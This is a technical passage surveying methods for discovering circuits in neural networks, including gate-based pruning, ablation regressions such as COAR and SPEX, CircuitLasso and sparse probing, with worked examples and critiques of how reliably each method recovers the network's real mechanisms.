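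**Subnetwork probing.** Cao and colleagues studied what linguistic information BERT, an earlier language model, contains. The usual approach trains a small classifier on the model's activations, but the classifier may learn the task on its own. They instead trained a mask over BERT's frozen weights together with a simple output layer. On dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words), the masked network scored 86.9, compared with 76.7 for a classifier with one hidden layer. A mask with only 72 gates, one for each weight matrix, still gave high accuracy on parsing and part-of-speech tagging. To get small subnetworks, they tried $\lambda$ at 1, 5, 25 and 125, and used the largest value that kept accuracy within 10% of a fully fine-tuned model's.

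**Edge Pruning**, by Bhaskar and colleagues, puts a gate on every edge. Each component then receives a different input, so the network can no longer use one running total as its residual stream. Instead, it stores the outputs of all earlier components and adds them up separately for each later component, which takes a lot of memory. With edge gates alone, training tended to stall with too many edges open, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each node, which multiplies the gates of all its outgoing edges and can close them together.

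To control the circuit's size, Bhaskar and colleagues add the term $\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$, where $s$ is the share of edges removed and $t$ is a target that rises during training. Gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep pushing $s$ towards $t$. A squared term can select sizes that a fixed penalty per component cannot. In the four-component example, replacing $\lambda|S|$ with $5(|S|-2)^2$ makes the best set a pair containing A or B. Runs usually end with $s$ slightly below $t$, so they advise setting $t$ above 1, which no circuit can reach. With that setting, the user learns the circuit's size only at the end of the run.

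One comparison used IOI prompts with 30 sentence patterns and removed 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small. Given 200 training prompts, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC over five hours and EAP 21 seconds. With 100,000 prompts and the same number of training steps, Edge Pruning took 51 minutes and EAP almost three and a half hours. Edge Pruning's advantage was much smaller on IOI with a single sentence pattern and on gendered pronouns, where the approximations that need less compute were already good.

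The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, on logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt gave only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges had an accuracy of 79.25%, close to the full model's 82%. However, it gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the prompts, so some of its errors were on different prompts. This search needed 32 H100 GPUs. Running attribution patching first and training gates only on the edges it ranks highly takes less compute. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reports that this is 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of faithfulness.

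**DiscoGP.** Yu and colleagues add a completeness loss, which penalises any preference among the possible answers when the network runs with the mask reversed, so that only the rejected parts remain. In the four-component example, this loss counts against {A, C, D} because it leaves out A's backup, B. On IOI, the rejected parts were 49.2% accurate, which is no better than guessing, but Edge Pruning's rejected parts scored 49.9% without this loss. The rejected parts can also fail because they lack an edge that every task needs, so their low accuracy doesn't establish that the sheaf contains everything relevant to IOI.

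Masking weights gave circuits much higher accuracy on six tasks that test grammatical agreement. With the removed parts set to zero, Edge Pruning's circuits were 50% to 88% accurate, circuits found by masking only weights were 94% to 98% accurate, and those found by DiscoGP, which masks weights and edges jointly, were 95% to 100% accurate.

**Node pruning.** *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* uses 55,465 gates for GPT-2 small. Closing a layer's gate also closes the gates of all its heads or neurons. The IOI circuit kept 34 of the 144 heads, with a KL divergence of 0.47 from the full network. Edge Pruning's circuit was closer but kept 82 heads and every MLP layer. Nine heads were enough for 99.2% accuracy on the task of completing the year in which a war ended.

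Because node pruning has no separate input for each component, it took six minutes and 6 GB of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. This let it run on Llama-3.1-8B with one 40 GB GPU. For IOI, it removed 91% of that model's heads but only 28% of its MLP layers. The method doesn't show which of the remaining components feed which others. The choice of $\lambda$ also depends on the model. Performance held until $\lambda$ reached 0.975 in GPT-2 and about 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B, then fell sharply.

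### Failures in training and rounding

Gates can remain partly open because a partial setting can match the full network's score with fewer components than fully open or closed gates would need. Suppose component P adds 4 to the logit difference and component Q subtracts 2, so the full network scores 2. A mask that opens P's gate halfway and closes Q's also scores 2, but incurs the sparsity penalty for only one component. Rounding P's gate to fully open or closed then changes the score to 4 or 0.

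The noise in the hard concrete gate discourages such solutions, because a gate with $\log\alpha$ near 0 takes a different value on every step and so gives an unreliable output. To check for gates that are stuck anyway, the experimenter can remove the noise and plot the values

$$\hat{g} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, \sigma(\log\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

Most gates should be at 0 or 1. If many lie in between, the circuit depends on the rounding rule. For example, a gate with $\log\alpha = -1$ has $\hat{g} = 0.22$, so rounding at 0.5 removes the component. Node pruning keeps any component whose gate is non-zero more than half the time, so it would keep this one, whose gate is non-zero 65% of the time.

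*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which uses subnetwork probing, also makes the gates binary only at inference. The final circuit may therefore never have run during training. Comparing the loss just before and after rounding shows how much this matters. DiscoGP has no partly open gates, but its final mask can still differ from the masks it trained on. If 32,000 edges each have a 1% chance of being open, about 320 are open on any training step, but all of them are closed in the final circuit.

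Overfitting is another risk, since a search may train tens of thousands of gates on 200 prompts. Detecting it requires testing on new prompts, but Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier work had evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them. They used separate prompts for training, validation and testing, with 36,084 test prompts for IOI. Training on 100,000 prompts instead of 200 reduced the test divergence only from 0.25 to 0.20, so 200 were nearly enough in that case.

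Testing a circuit on new prompts of the same kind cannot reveal a shortcut that works on all of them. In the task about the war, a circuit could score well by always predicting a late year such as 99. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* therefore scores only years more than ten away from the starting year, adding the probability of later years and subtracting that of earlier ones. This reduces the benefit of the shortcut, though it would still succeed for many starting years.

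### Whether the mask finds a solution or builds one

A search over the 85 million weights of GPT-2 small could build a new solution instead of finding the one the network already uses. Using 200 IOI prompts does little to prevent this, because the search only has to fit 200 yes-or-no answers.

Cao and colleagues tested for this by training masks on randomised versions of BERT. If a mask performs well on random weights, the mask and the output layer must have supplied much of the solution themselves. These are the scores with one gate per neuron:

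| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained token vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Named entity recognition | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the mask lost only six points when the layers were random. Cao and colleagues expected a high score because the trained token vectors identify each word, and many words have one usual part of speech. A score of 93.4 is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers do the tagging. The 33-point gap on parsing is much better evidence that the mask relied on something BERT had learned. Fine-tuning all the weights of the randomised layers raised the parsing score to 79.1, so ordinary training was far better than masking at creating a parser.

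The remaining weights were spread evenly over the layers in the randomised network, but in trained BERT they were concentrated in different layers for each task. Those for part-of-speech tagging were concentrated in the lowest layers, followed by those for parsing and then those for named entities.

The result of this control doesn't extend to finer masks. Cao and colleagues used about 55,000 neuron gates, whereas gating the individual weights of the same matrices would take 42 million gates and give training far more freedom to build something new. Anyone using DiscoGP's weight gates would need to repeat the control with weight gates on the task in question.

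A circuit that outperforms the network is another warning sign. On one set of IOI prompts, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports an average logit difference of 3.6 for Edge Pruning's circuit, which was trained only to match the network's outputs. Node pruning's circuit, whose training also included a loss for separating the two names, reached 5.0, and DiscoGP's reached 8.8. Removing heads that work against the right answer could explain some of the increase without any new mechanism. But a circuit with more than twice the network's preference for the right name does not describe how the network arrives at its own preference.

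Training with counterfactual replacements makes it harder to learn some solutions that the full network doesn't use, because the replaced activations favour the wrong answer and the circuit must produce the right one despite them. Such solutions remain possible, and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the network's computation. High accuracy doesn't show that a mask has found the network's own mechanism either, since Chen and colleagues trained two masks for indirect object identification (IOI) that both scored 100% and shared almost no edges.

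Networks with a known program provide a more direct test. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on two compiled transformers, one that calculates the proportion of "x" characters so far and one that reverses a list, and recovered both reference circuits exactly. But these networks have only two and three layers, so they contain few spare components that a mask could select to form an alternative circuit.

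In a real language model, the experimenter can check what the selected heads do. Node pruning kept 58 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B for IOI. In the last two layers, some of these heads attend to the indirect object and raise its logit, while others attend to the repeated name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues found a similar circuit by hand in GPT-2 small. This is evidence that the mask found an existing mechanism, provided that the heads behave the same way in the intact network. The heads' behaviour doesn't show what the MLP neurons contribute, although the circuit keeps three quarters of the MLP layers.

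## Fitting sparse regressions to ablation results and activations

A trained mask describes one circuit, and a researcher who wants a smaller one has to train another mask. A regression on ablation results gives a formula that estimates $f(S)$ for any set $S$, so the researcher can fit it once and then look for the best set of each size without running the network again. Other researchers fit regressions to the activations of an unaltered network to find out which components influence which others.

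Sparse regressions on ablation results and on activations can look identical, but the first use experimental data and the second use observational data. In a random ablation experiment, researchers choose which components to ablate at random, so any systematic difference in the output is an effect of the ablations. When activations are recorded from an unaltered network, two of them may be correlated because one influences the other or because both depend on the same word in the prompt.

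When there are thousands of candidates, researchers often use Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Given $m$ observations of an output $y$ and variables $x_j$, Lasso minimises

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

If the variables are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, Lasso moves each ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda = 1$, coefficients of 3, 0.8 and −2 become 2, 0 and −1. The objective is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, which can happen when training gates.

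### Regressing the output on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a single input, it fits the formula

$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j.$$

To get the data, COAR ablates a random subset containing a fixed share of the components, by setting their weights to zero, and records the output. It repeats this thousands of times and then finds $b$ and the coefficients $w_j$ by least squares. The output is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one. Shah and colleagues tested the formulas by predicting the results of new random ablations:

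| Network and data | Components | Share ablated | Runs used to fit | Correlation with new results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

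On ResNet-50, the best of the four alternatives was scoring each filter by ablating it alone, which gave a correlation of only 0.34. COAR still beat the alternatives with between a half and a fifth as many runs, so its lead doesn't come only from using more computation. Ablating one filter measures its effect when the rest of the network is intact, whereas COAR's coefficient averages the filter's effect over many networks that each lack about 1,100 other filters.

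Shah and colleagues also used the coefficients to make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence". They looked for filters whose coefficients were much higher on pictures of such fences than on other pictures. Ablating eight of these filters reduced accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy.

A linear formula can predict ablation results well and still lead to a bad selection. Suppose each component in the four-component example stays intact with probability 1/2. Keeping A adds 6 if B is absent and nothing if B is present, an average of 3. Keeping C adds 4 if D is present and nothing if D is absent, an average of 2. The coefficients for A, B, C and D are therefore 3, 3, 2 and 2, the same as the path-averaged scores. The formula explains two thirds of the variance in $f$, with a correlation of 0.82, which is close to COAR's result on GPT-2. But it leads to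 the same bad choice of three components as the path-averaged scores.

The coefficients also depend on how much the experimenter ablates. If each component stays intact with probability $p$, the coefficient is $6(1-p)$ for A and B and $4p$ for C and D. At $p = 0.95$ these are 0.3 and 3.8, so the ranking reverses. COAR leaves at least 90% of the network intact, so its coefficients describe the effects of small changes to the full network. A component with a good backup therefore gets a low score. Isolating a circuit is a much larger change, since keeping only 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads means ablating 82% of them. On ResNet-18, COAR's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the ablated share rose from 10% to 15%.

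Any problem with the chosen ablation also affects the regression because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the coefficients include the effect of the unusual inputs that later layers receive after an ablation.

### Adding interactions

For the four-component example, multiplying out the earlier formula for the gates gives

$$f = 6(a + b - ab) + 4cd.$$

The −6 on $ab$ shows that A and B are redundant, and the +4 on $cd$ shows that C and D cooperate. A regression that includes products of the variables can recover this formula, and with it the best set of each size. But the number of possible products grows very fast. For 96 attention heads, there are 4,560 pairs, 142,880 triples and about $8 \times 10^{28}$ products of all sizes.

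Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing all these products. They write $f$ as a Fourier expansion, here with $S$ as the set of intact items:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Each set $T$ contributes its coefficient $F(T)$ with a plus sign if $S$ contains an even number of its members and a minus sign if it contains an odd number. In the four-component example, only seven of the 16 coefficients are non-zero:

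| Set $T$ | $F(T)$ |
|---|---|
| Empty set | 5.5 |
| {A}, {B} | −1.5 each |
| {C}, {D} | −1 each |
| {A, B} | −1.5 |
| {C, D} | 1 |

These determine the coefficients on the products. No larger set with a non-zero coefficient contains {A, B} or {C, D}, so the coefficient on $ab$ is $4 \times -1.5 = -6$ and the one on $cd$ is $4 \times 1 = 4$.

If every subset is equally likely, the terms of the Fourier form are uncorrelated, whereas the product-form terms $a$ and $ab$ have a correlation of 0.58. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which used the product form, failed in practice because the correlation between terms amplified noise.

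SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero. It removes items in a regular pattern that makes the coefficients add up in groups. If a group has only one large coefficient, the group's total is a good estimate of it, but the set of items it belongs to is still unknown. To find the set, SPEX repeats the runs with certain items switched from present to absent or vice versa. The total changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the switched items. Switching one item at a time would take $n$ repetitions for $n$ items. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code to determine the switches, which takes only about $5 \log n$ repetitions for sets of up to five items and tolerates some noise.

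Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to prompts, analysing up to about 1,000 words or sentences at a time. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", it found the joint effect of "never" and "fails", whereas methods that score each word alone gave both words a positive score.

### Boosted trees as a substitute for the network

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 items, which is a lot for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by using a second regularity, which they call hierarchy. When a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets with the largest coefficients and dropped one item at a time from each. Over 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

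ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Remove random subsets of the items and record the network's output each time.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a series of small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones, and each split asks whether one item is present.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the text and image tasks.
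4. Optionally, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the original results.

Step 3 needs no further runs of the network. A leaf with value $v$ has one coefficient, $F(\emptyset) = v$. Where a tree splits on item $i$, let $F_0$ be the coefficients of the branch where $i$ is absent and $F_1$ those of the branch where it is present. The combined coefficients are

$$F(T) = \frac{F_0(T) + F_1(T)}{2}, \qquad F(T \cup \{i\}) = \frac{F_0(T) - F_1(T)}{2}.$$

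For example, the tree for $4cd$ splits on C and, if C is present, on D. The split on D has leaves of 0 and 4, which gives 2 for the empty set and −2 for {D}. Combining this with the zero from the branch without C gives 1 for the empty set, −1 for {C}, −1 for {D} and 1 for {C, D}. The last three match the table.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because they choose one split at a time. C has an average effect, so the tree splits on C and can then split on D. But if the output were 4 when exactly one of C and D was intact, neither would have an average effect alone, and a first split on either would not improve the fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do badly when a function has large interactions among five items without smaller interactions among subsets of those items.

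ProxySPEX selects a set by maximising the fitted formula with an integer programming solver. It replaces each product, such as $cd$, with an extra 0-or-1 variable that can be 1 only if C and D are both in the set. This takes much less time than running the language model.

### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, using MMLU questions about US history. They removed heads from one group of three layers at a time (1–3, 14–16 or 30–32) and left the rest of the network intact. Each group has 96 heads. They set the outputs of removed heads to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. The value function was accuracy on 120 questions, which they measured for 5,000 random subsets of heads per group. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

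ProxySPEX was compared with two other ways to choose which heads to keep. The first was Lasso, which used the same 5,000 results, so the difference between the two comes from the interactions that ProxySPEX includes. The second was to draw 5,000 random sets of the required size and take the one with the highest accuracy on the 120 questions. On 111 new questions, ProxySPEX's selections had higher accuracy than the other two in all three groups of layers and at all three sizes tested.

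This is good evidence that interactions between heads matter for selection, but the experiment is small. Each test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, and all the questions come from one school subject. The random subsets usually kept about half of the heads, so the formula has to extrapolate when the target subset is much smaller. The experiment also leaves 29 layers untouched, so the selected heads are not a circuit for answering history questions.

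In the fitted formulas, interactions accounted for more of the variation at deeper layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. The scaling step creates some of these same-layer interactions, because removing one head increases the output of the others in its layer. But the scaling step applies in every group, so it doesn't by itself explain why the interactions grew with depth.

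### CircuitLasso

Ablation experiments need a separate run for every subset. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid ablation altogether and infer a circuit from ordinary activations. Their method, CircuitLasso, has four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of prompts and their counterfactual versions, and record the activations of every component, averaged over the tokens of each prompt.
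2. Put the components in the order in which the network computes them.
3. Use Lasso to predict each component's activations from those of all earlier components.
4. Read the edges of the circuit from the non-zero coefficients.

In matrix form, if $X$ holds one row of activations per unit and one column per prompt, the method minimises

$$\|X - A^\top X\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1,$$

where $A_{ij}$ must be zero unless unit $i$ comes before unit $j$. Methods that infer causal graphs from data usually have to work out the direction of each edge, but here the architecture supplies it. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes. The cost of the regression grows with the square of the number of places in the network it covers, so it is not cheaper than EAP-IG in every case.

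Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They used 16 synthetic tasks and a version of IOI, and measured the structural Hamming distance, the number of missed edges plus spurious ones.

| Method | Mean distance, 17 tasks | Mean time | Missed edges, 16 synthetic tasks | Spurious edges, 16 synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 1.90 | 0.44 |
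| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 2.23 | 0.85 |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and nearly as accurate. A version that allows non-linear relationships reduced the mean distance to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

These distances are less impressive than they look because the 16 synthetic circuits have only 3.3 edges on average. A method that selected no edges would have a mean distance of 3.3, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso and 2.2 for EAP-IG. Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors. It found 40% of a circuit's edges on average, while EAP-IG found 49%. On one task, both methods missed all three true edges and added two spurious ones. The results support the claim that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG, but neither method recovered these circuits well.

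Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small, using learned features as the units and 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. Some edges made sense, such as those in a chain of features for words ending in "-self" that ran from layer 8 to layer 12. Others were spurious, including one from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentence.

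In one of their sentences, "He said that himself was hungry", this edge cannot be a step in the computation. GPT-2 calculates the activations at each token from that token and earlier ones, so a feature that responds to "hungry" cannot affect the activations at "himself". Averaging over tokens discards the order of the words, so the regression cannot rule the edge out.

When Yin and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2, those in their circuit accounted for the model's grammaticality judgements about as well as features chosen by SHIFT, a method based on activation patching. They tested individual edges only by setting coefficients to zero in the fitted regression. This shows which edges the regression depends on, but GPT-2 may depend on different ones. They say that the edge weights are not exact causal effects and serve only to rank possible dependencies.

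### Sparse probing

An observational regression can also predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts such a property from a network's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited each probe to at most $k$ neurons from one MLP layer, so training the probe also selects neurons. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

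Finding the $k$ neurons that best predict a property of the text is a subset selection problem, which is NP-hard. Gurnee and colleagues first discard most of the neurons, keeping those whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property. For small $k$, they then use an optimisation method that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger $k$, they train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest coefficients, and repeat with fewer neurons each time. The proof of optimality doesn't cover the discarded neurons, which might have been useful in combination.

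Choosing neurons jointly matters because of superposition. "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" describes three neurons in one layer that each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. But a property that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. A network might have one neuron for each sport, and a probe for athletes would then need all of them.

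A neuron can predict a property perfectly even if the network does not use that neuron. Suppose a neuron is active only on French text, but its output weights are all zero. A probe would select it, although ablating it would change nothing. Prediction shows the information is present in the neuron, but showing that later layers use it requires an intervention.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore ablated the neurons their probes had found. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one French neuron to zero increased the prediction loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same experiment increased the loss on French by only 0.2%. So the models use these neurons, but a neuron that identifies French very well may contribute little to how a large model processes it.

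A probe can also miss neurons that the network uses. If two neurons carry the same information, the second adds nothing to the prediction, so a sparse probe leaves it out. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the selected neurons and probing again to find the others. Results also depend on which examples the data includes. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings.

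### When Lasso recovers the true variables

CircuitLasso's edges are meaningful only if Lasso selects exactly the variables that affect the target, which is called support recovery. Yin and colleagues state that Lasso still does this, up to constants, when the true relationships are moderately non-linear. But Lasso can fail even when the relationship is exactly linear and the data is unlimited.

Let $S$ now be the set of variables that truly affect $y$, and let $s$ be the list of their signs: +1 for a cause that raises $y$ and −1 for one that lowers it. With all variables scaled to variance 1, let $R_{SS}$ be the matrix of correlations among the true causes, and $R_{jS}$ the row of correlations between an outside variable $j$ and those causes. The irrepresentable condition is

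$$\big|\, R_{jS}\, R_{SS}^{-1}\, s \,\big| < 1 \quad \text{for every } j \notin S.$$

In words, if we regress an outside variable on the true causes and add up the coefficients, reversing the sign for any cause that lowers $y$, the total must lie between −1 and 1. If this holds for every outside variable, Lasso finds the right set given enough data and a suitable $\lambda$. If the total is above 1 or below −1 for even one, no value of $\lambda$ gives the right set with the right signs.

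The condition follows from how the penalty works. At the minimum, every variable that Lasso selects has a covariance of exactly $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$ with the prediction error, and every other variable has a covariance between those limits. Suppose Lasso has selected exactly the true causes. The penalty makes their coefficients too small by $\lambda R_{SS}^{-1} s$, so part of their effect remains in the error. A variable $j$ outside this set has a covariance of $\lambda R_{jS} R_{SS}^{-1} s$ with that remaining part. If the absolute value of this covariance is greater than $\lambda$, Lasso has to select $j$ as well. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help because the covariance and the limit both scale with it.

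Here is a case in which the condition fails. Let $y = X_1 + X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated, and let $Z$ be a component outside the circuit that has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. $R_{SS}$ is then the identity matrix, and the total is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$. With unlimited data, Lasso gives these coefficients:

| $\lambda$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
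| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

$Z$ has a non-zero coefficient at every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.2, and above 0.7 it is the only variable left. Raising its coefficient by 0.1 allows the other two to fall by 0.06 each, which lowers the penalty. Regression without a penalty would give the correct coefficients of 1, 1 and 0 here. But with finite, noisy data it gives almost every candidate a non-zero coefficient, so it doesn't select anything.

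The signs of the coefficients matter as well as the correlations. If $y$ were $X_1 - X_2$, the total would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, and Lasso would correctly leave $Z$ out. It would also leave $Z$ out if the two causes had the same sign but $Z$'s correlation with each were 0.4, since the total would be only 0.8.

### Correlated activations

A transformer can easily contain a component like $Z$. Suppose two heads $X_1$ and $X_2$ write to the residual stream, and a later component $Y$ adds their outputs. Another head $Z$ also reads both outputs, but $Y$ does not use the result. $Z$ is still correlated with both true causes of $Y$, so CircuitLasso may draw an edge from $Z$ to $Y$.

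The problem gets worse as the number of causes increases. With ten uncorrelated causes whose coefficients have the same sign, an outside component breaks the condition if its correlation with each is just over 0.1. Later components in a transformer read a stream that contains the outputs of all the earlier ones, so weak correlations with many components are likely. Researchers cannot check the condition on an ordinary task, because they would need to know the true causes they are trying to find. They can check it on networks with known circuits, such as those in InterpBench.

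Lasso also does not correct for causes that are missing from the data. If a token vector affects both an early head and a later one, and the regression includes only the heads, the early head will help predict the later one even if no information passes between them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their list of causes is incomplete, because their regression leaves out some of the contributions the residual stream carries.

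The regressions are also ambiguous because each layer adds its result to the residual stream. In the GPT-2 study, the units came from the full output of each layer, which includes everything carried over from the layer before. A "-self" feature in layer 9 can therefore predict the one in layer 10 even if layer 10 does nothing with the information. The chain from layer 8 to layer 12 may show only that the stream preserved this information.

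The irrepresentable condition always holds if the experimenter decides at random, and independently for each component, whether to ablate it. The variables that record those decisions are then uncorrelated, so $R_{jS}$ is zero. The terms in a Fourier expansion are also uncorrelated when all subsets are equally likely, so the condition holds for them too. With enough runs, Lasso can therefore find the components that have an average effect on the output under that ablation.

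Observational regression can still save computation by shortlisting edges for activation patching. If it reduces the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small to 200, patching can test them all with a total of 200 runs per prompt. Testing the shortlist removes spurious edges, such as the one from hunger to "-self", but it cannot recover edges that Lasso missed, which were the more common error on InterpBench.

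## Selecting prompts and training examples

The circuit a search finds depends on the prompts as well as the network, because $f(S)$ is an average over the prompts the researcher chose. If the network uses one mechanism on some prompts and another on the rest, the search can return a single circuit that contains both. Training examples also matter, because they determine which mechanisms the network has. Researchers have applied selection methods to both prompts and training examples, grouping prompts to get clearer circuits and looking for the training examples that formed a given component.

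### What an average over prompts can hide

Suppose a task has two types of prompt, and the network uses partly different heads for each. A typical search ranks each head by the absolute value of its average score.

| Head | Score on type 1 | Score on type 2 | Average, half of each | Average, 10% type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 2.4 |

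When there are equal numbers of each type of prompt, heads 1 and 2 rank highest. They look like two steps of one procedure, although no prompt uses both. Head 4 ranks last because its effects, though large on every prompt, cancel out. When only 10% of the prompts are type 2, heads 1 and 4 rank highest, and the circuit omits the head that matters most for type 2.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such a mixture on purpose. One of their tasks was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, where the model reads which box holds which object, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C. It should then complete "Box D contains the" with "key". They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness separately on new prompts from each task. These are the results for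 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are almost useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Comparing its edges with those of the separate circuits shows that it combines two mechanisms, which can't be seen from its faithfulness. Of its edges, 28% occur in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

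All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, but it scores just as well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit was therefore replaceable, and the 5% budget was large enough for both mechanisms. A smaller budget might have forced the search to favour one task. Plain EAP, whose scores are less accurate, did favour one task. Its mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding.

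### Circuits for different versions of one task

Researchers rarely mix addition with entity binding by accident, but a single task can also contain several mechanisms. The IOI task has two common name orders. In the ABBA order, the indirect object comes first ("When Mary and John went"). In the BABA order, the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went"). Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each order and tested it on both:

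| Model and scoring method | ABBA circuit on ABBA | BABA circuit on ABBA | BABA circuit on BABA | ABBA circuit on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small, exact patching | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EAP-IG | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EAP-IG | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

In GPT-2 small, a circuit found using only ABBA prompts recovers about half of the behaviour on BABA prompts, but a circuit found using only BABA prompts works about as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit does. In Qwen, the order of the names hardly matters.

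Pooling the two orders does not solve the problem. With exact patching, the circuit found in GPT-2 small using the pooled prompts scored 0.94 on a pooled test set, 0.95 on BABA alone and 0.57 on ABBA alone. The last two scores average 0.76, so the pooled score depended almost entirely on the BABA prompts, either because there were more of them or because the logit difference varies more on them. The poor result on ABBA was therefore not visible in the pooled score.

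Rai and colleagues made 32 such variants of four tasks and compared 136 pairs across three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored below the target variant's own circuit by more than the error they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in seven.

Four of the seven pairs were versions of IOI. When labels such as "Person X" replaced the names, the circuit for each version failed on the other in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

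The other three pairs came from entity binding with a list of eight items. In Qwen, the circuits for questions about the first, second and third items all scored at least 0.68 on questions about any of the first seven items, but only 0.27 to 0.39 on questions about the eighth. The eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93 on those questions. This suggests that Qwen uses something extra or different for the last item.

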